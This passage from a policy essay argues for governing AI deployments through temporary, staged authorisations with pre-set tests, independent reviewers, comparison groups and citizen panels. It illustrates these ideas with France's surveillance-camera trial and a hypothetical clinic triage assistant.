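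Very few alerts led anyone to act. The Cannes film festival produced 37,194 alarms, and none required sending an officer. The town's only call-out came later, at a Christmas market, for a blunt sword won at a fairground stall. The Paris police credited the software with a single intervention, but they had kept no statistics during the Olympics because officers were not yet familiar with it. The committee thought the low number of interventions was largely due to the enormous police presence, since people on the spot usually noticed a problem first.

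The committee called the practical benefit limited but real. It found no breach of the law but warned that the public could get used to this kind of surveillance. It concluded that the trial was too unusual to support a general verdict on the technology, and that ending or extending it was a political choice outside the committee's remit.

Parliament first tried to extend the trial by adding an amendment to a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, found that the amendment was unrelated to the bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the technology. The trial had already expired by then, and it had no legal basis for at least ten months.

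The government tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, although the new end date, 31 December 2027, was two years before those Games. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a supporter argued that the law for the 2024 Games, passed only a year before those Games, had left too little time to prepare the first trial, but added that a trial should not go on for ever. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension, and *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have cut it by a year. Both failed. The Sénat, the upper house, adopted the final text in February 2026 (*Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, Sénat, 2026).

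Five months later the government asked for three more years. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) moved the end date to 31 December 2030 and added political events, such as summits, and vulnerable public places that the interior minister would list. It also changed 2027 to 2030 in the paragraph requiring an evaluation report, so Parliament would apparently extend the trial without waiting for the next report. Fégné, Garot and colleagues proposed keeping 2027 because the trial's results were already known.

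The extension became Article 50 of a wider security law, RIPOST. The Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on 14 August, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reports. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), police can now get permission to use the software around a listed place for up to three months, and can renew that permission for as long as the threat lasts. In September it was still unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue.

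### Did the evaluation change the decision?

The evaluation probably helped keep the trial temporary. Some members of parliament had wanted to make the software generally available before the trial began. In 2025 a fact-finding mission of the Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the trial permanent or abandoning it. Opponents could also quote the committee's figures in debates.

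But the evaluation did not stop the trial from growing, and it is hard to see what finding would have. Good results would have supported a permanent law, while the weak results were used to argue for a longer and wider trial that would produce better evidence. The government justified the wider scope as a way to test the software in more varied conditions. That is a reasonable scientific argument, but a legislature can repeat it at every expiry date. The only interruption came from the Constitutional Council, on procedural grounds.

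### Tests written before the first grant

The French law required an evaluation but did not specify what result would end the trial. Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for overseers to lower their standards as they get used to a technology, or to choose a flattering measure afterwards. RATP's closed-area alerts did well on accuracy but badly on usefulness, since only 11 of 1,546 mattered in practice. Legislators should choose between such measures before anyone knows which one favours the developer.

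Medical research offers some evidence that this works. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand. Other changes in research practice may also have contributed to the drop.

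Registration is not enough unless someone checks the results against the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials published in leading medical journals with their original plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly. A developer can also train its system to pass a known test, so the reviewer should keep some of the test cases secret. A legislature that dislikes the result can still amend the law.

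### A reviewer with access to the evidence

Reviewers who rely on a developer for data or money may see only what the developer wants them to see. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a useful model for avoiding this. Since the 1980s, a senior lawyer from outside government has reported regularly on how the country's terrorism laws are working. The reviewer has security clearance, reads secret documents and questions police and intelligence officers. Ministers must put the statutory reports before Parliament.

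The reviewer can only make recommendations, which ministers sometimes ignore for years. Lord Carlile, who held the post from 2001 to 2011, repeatedly criticised the police for overusing a power to search people without suspicion. They still carried out 101,248 such searches in the year to March 2010, and none led to an arrest for terrorism. The government suspended the power that July, after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against it. The court cited Carlile's reports, so they had an effect once a body with the power to decide used them.

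His successor, David Anderson, had more direct influence. In 2015 he recommended that judges instead of ministers authorise interception warrants. The following year Parliament required approval from both.

The model has two weaknesses that a technology law should fix. The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer, and one part-time lawyer with a few assistants could not inspect an AI system used in thousands of places. A legislature could have an opposition-led committee make the appointment and set the reviewer's budget in advance for the whole term. The reviewer also needs the right to see the system's original logs and the power to require records from users, because an agency could otherwise avoid an awkward finding by keeping no statistics.

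### Assessments without the technology

If reviewers need AI to get through the evidence, they can check its work by having people assess a random sample without it and comparing the two sets of answers.

Human reviewers have to reach their own conclusions before they see the system's answer, because otherwise they may do little more than approve it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong.

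The sample need not be large to catch a common error. Suppose an AI system sorts 20,000 incident reports, and 2 percent of those it marks "harmless" are not. If people read 300 of the reports marked harmless, they have a 99.8 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the error rate is 0.2 percent, the chance falls to about 45 percent. The check also fails if the readers can no longer recognise mistakes, or learned the job from the same system.

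### Places that go without it

Once everyone uses a technology, nobody can easily tell what it has changed. Keeping some places without it preserves a basis for comparison and a group of people whose expectations have formed differently.

Facebook created a comparison of this kind by accident when it opened to one American college after another from 2004, before opening to the general public in September 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates to compare students' answers to health surveys. They found, in a paper published in 2022, that Facebook's arrival had made students' mental health worse. The comparison had been available for only two and a half years, and nobody with the power to slow Facebook down was looking at it during that time.

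Comparison groups are hard to maintain because people don't like to wait for something they think is good. In 1998 Mexico started paying poor families in 320 villages to keep their children in school and attend clinics, and left out 186 similar villages for comparison. The 186 villages joined about a year and a half later. A comparison also weakens if people in the comparison group can get the technology elsewhere, and if the technology treats a fatal disease, withholding it for long could be unethical.

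### Citizens chosen by lot

A panel of randomly chosen citizens has no campaign donors and does not face reelection. If it meets for several weekends and hears from both sides, a burst of advertising or AI persuasion should have less effect on its members.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 such members and a judge as chair. In 2017, 64 percent of its voting members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. The next year, 66 percent of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. This suggests that a panel can reach a conclusion the wider public will accept, but it doesn't show that a panel would resist a determined attempt to influence its members.

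Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefings can strongly influence the panel, and members may ask a chatbot about the evidence at home. A randomly selected panel may also not reflect public opinion. If 55 percent of the public supports a technology, about one in six panels of 99 would start with a majority against it. Governments can also ignore a panel's advice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention unfiltered, but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. A panel is therefore better suited to forcing a public vote in the legislature than to making the final decision.

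### A second decider elsewhere

A foreign regulator is less likely to depend on the same company's taxes, jobs and donations. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so the next day. The American regulator, which had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing, grounded it on 13 March. The American regulator allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but European regulators did so only in January 2021, after finishing their own review.

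The same case shows the weakness of this safeguard, because European regulators had largely relied on the American assessment before the crashes. A second approval adds little if the second body trusts the first or depends on the same technology. A foreign regulator might also refuse in order to help its own industry. Requiring its consent only for expansion would limit that power, because the regulator could not take a service away from people who already use it.

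### A specimen authorization

Suppose a country of 50 million people has 10,000 medical clinics, each with 5,000 patients. A company offers an AI assistant that answers patients' messages and decides who needs to see a doctor and how soon. It is cheap and popular, and could reach most clinics within two years. The rules and figures below are illustrative.

| Part of the law | Rule |
|---|---|
| Term | Three years, from January 2031 to December 2033 |
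| Stages | 100 clinics in 2031, 1,000 in 2032 and 5,000 in 2033, each needing the regulator's approval |
| Comparison | A lottery among volunteers selects the first clinics, and 1,000 others that agree to go without the assistant |
| Tests | No clear rise in seriously delayed diagnoses over the comparison clinics; shutdown cost per clinic grows by no more than 60 percent a year |
| Reviewers | An independent reviewer, with unaided readings of sampled cases, and a panel of 99 citizens |
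| Voters and majority | In a legislature of 100, 51 votes to renew at the present size; 60 to expand, or to renew after a failed test |
| Second decider | A partner country's regulator must also agree to any expansion |
| Default | If the legislature refuses or does not vote, clinics stop within six months; if the review is late, existing clinics get at most one extra year |
| Rehearsal | Clinics work two days a month without the assistant, and one region goes without it for a week each year |

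The 60 percent limit comes from the earlier rule for the longest safe term. Suppose that stopping a harmful assistant would avoid ten times as much harm per clinic as stopping initially costs. The three-year term, a year's delay and six months of winding down total four and a half years. If the cost rose by 67 percent a year, it would grow about tenfold in that time, so a 60 percent limit leaves a small margin.

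After three years of 60 percent annual growth, however, the cost would be 4.1 times its starting level. A second three-year term would be safe only if growth then fell to about 22 percent a year. The law should set that lower limit from the start, since the developer and the clinics will have more reason to resist it later.

#### Slow adoption with visible harm

In the first case, only 40 clinics sign up in 2031. With 200,000 patients, they would normally have about 100 seriously delayed diagnoses in a year. But the assistant keeps telling people with chest pain to wait, so the clinics have 160, far more than chance is likely to explain.

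The rules work well here. The failed test stops the assistant from reaching 1,000 clinics, and 41 legislators can prevent its renewal. Staff have kept in practice, so the clinics can go back to their old methods. A good ordinary regulator might also have stopped the assistant, but because the test is already in the law, the developer can't spend a year arguing about what counts as harm.

The design is less useful if adoption is slow and the harm is moderate. Ten clinics would normally have about 25 delayed diagnoses. A 20 percent increase would add five, which could easily be chance. The regulator would have to hold the assistant at its first stage until more clinics joined, even though it might be safe.

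#### Fast adoption with hidden harm

In the second case, the clinics fill every available place at once. The assistant is excellent with urgent problems but misses early signs of some slow-growing cancers. This increases seriously delayed diagnoses by 20 percent, from 50 to 60 per 100,000 patients seen in a year, but the delays are discovered only four years later. The assistant passes all its tests in 2033, and the legislature renews it for three years in the same 5,000 clinics.

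The first evidence arrives in 2035, from the 500,000 patients of the original 100 clinics. They have about 300 delayed diagnoses from 2031 instead of 250. The reviewer has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large by comparing these clinics with 1,000 others, or less if clinics vary a lot for other reasons. Results from the second stage should settle the question in 2036, before the next renewal vote. If the clinics have kept to the limits on shutdown cost, that cost has reached 7.4 times its starting level, so stopping is still worthwhile.

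The law has then kept the permission revocable, but by the end of 2036 the assistant will have delayed about 10,500 diagnoses. A limit of 1,000 clinics throughout would have kept that number to about 2,500. If the assistant is good, though, the limit denies many people its benefits for years. Legislators have to decide how much hidden harm to risk before they know whether there is any.

This design is also easy to undermine. If half the patients at the comparison clinics use the same assistant on their phones, the measured difference halves, and the reviewer needs about four times as many patients to detect it. The comparison clinics must also go without the assistant for six years while neighbouring clinics offer this popular service. If they adopt it in 2034, the extra cancers may be mistaken for a national trend.

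#### Overseers who already depend on the system

In the third case, the legislature passes the same law in 2031, but 8,000 clinics already use the assistant. The regulator uses it to sort incident reports, and legislators' staff use it to write briefings. Nobody measured how the clinics performed before it arrived. The 2,000 clinics that have not adopted it are mostly small and rural, so they make a poor comparison group.

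The law fails almost immediately. Its first stage would require 7,900 clinics to give up the assistant, and the first regional rehearsal goes so badly that the government ends it after a day. Legislators will probably exempt every existing user. Even if they follow proper procedure in the renewal vote, 51 votes in favor will be little evidence of whether they could have refused.

Some measures can still help. The legislature could grant a one-year permission to existing users only, and pay 500 clinics, chosen by lottery, to hire staff and work without the assistant. After a year or two, those clinics would provide a fairer comparison and staff who could train others. A regulator from a country that had barely adopted the assistant could also examine the evidence. But overseers who rely on the assistant would have to support these measures, and they may sincerely see no reason to spend the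 money.

### When the tests go out of date

A test written in 2030 may measure the wrong thing by 2033. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats often preceded sudden death. An American trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Of about 750 patients in each group, 63 died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo. Under a law that renewed approval whenever a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats, both drugs would have stayed approved despite the additional deaths.

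Legislators must therefore be able to change the tests, but not during an argument over a bad result. The specimen law could let 51 members adopt a new test that takes effect in the next term. Until then, the reviewer would publish results under both tests to show whether the change altered the verdict. For an urgent correction, 60 members could apply the new test at once. These rules would delay some improvements, but the delay is justified because they would also make it harder to save a failing system by changing the definition of failure.

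The moral objection is more difficult. Jefferson denied that one generation could bind another, and people in 2040 may have good reasons to reject a standard set in 2030. Suppose the specimen law also required 80 percent of patients to have a regular doctor who knows them. Patients in 2040 might prefer an assistant that answers at three in the morning and never forgets their history. Under the rule for failed tests, 41 legislators could then impose the preferences of 2030 on everyone else.

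For this reason, a failed test should trigger the 60-vote rule only if it concerns serious physical harm. People with very different values can agree that a late cancer diagnosis is bad. The reviewer should still measure how many patients have a regular doctor, because later legislators need to know what has changed. But a simple majority should be free to decide that having a regular doctor no longer matters.

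The assistant itself may also have changed what patients want. John Stuart Mill argued that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, though he accepted that people can lose their capacity for the better one through disuse. The comparison clinics allow a version of Mill's test, in which a lottery could move some patients from a regular doctor to the assistant and others in the other direction. If both groups came to prefer the assistant, legislators would have a good reason to drop the old standard. If each group preferred whatever it had used first, habit would be a more likely explanation.
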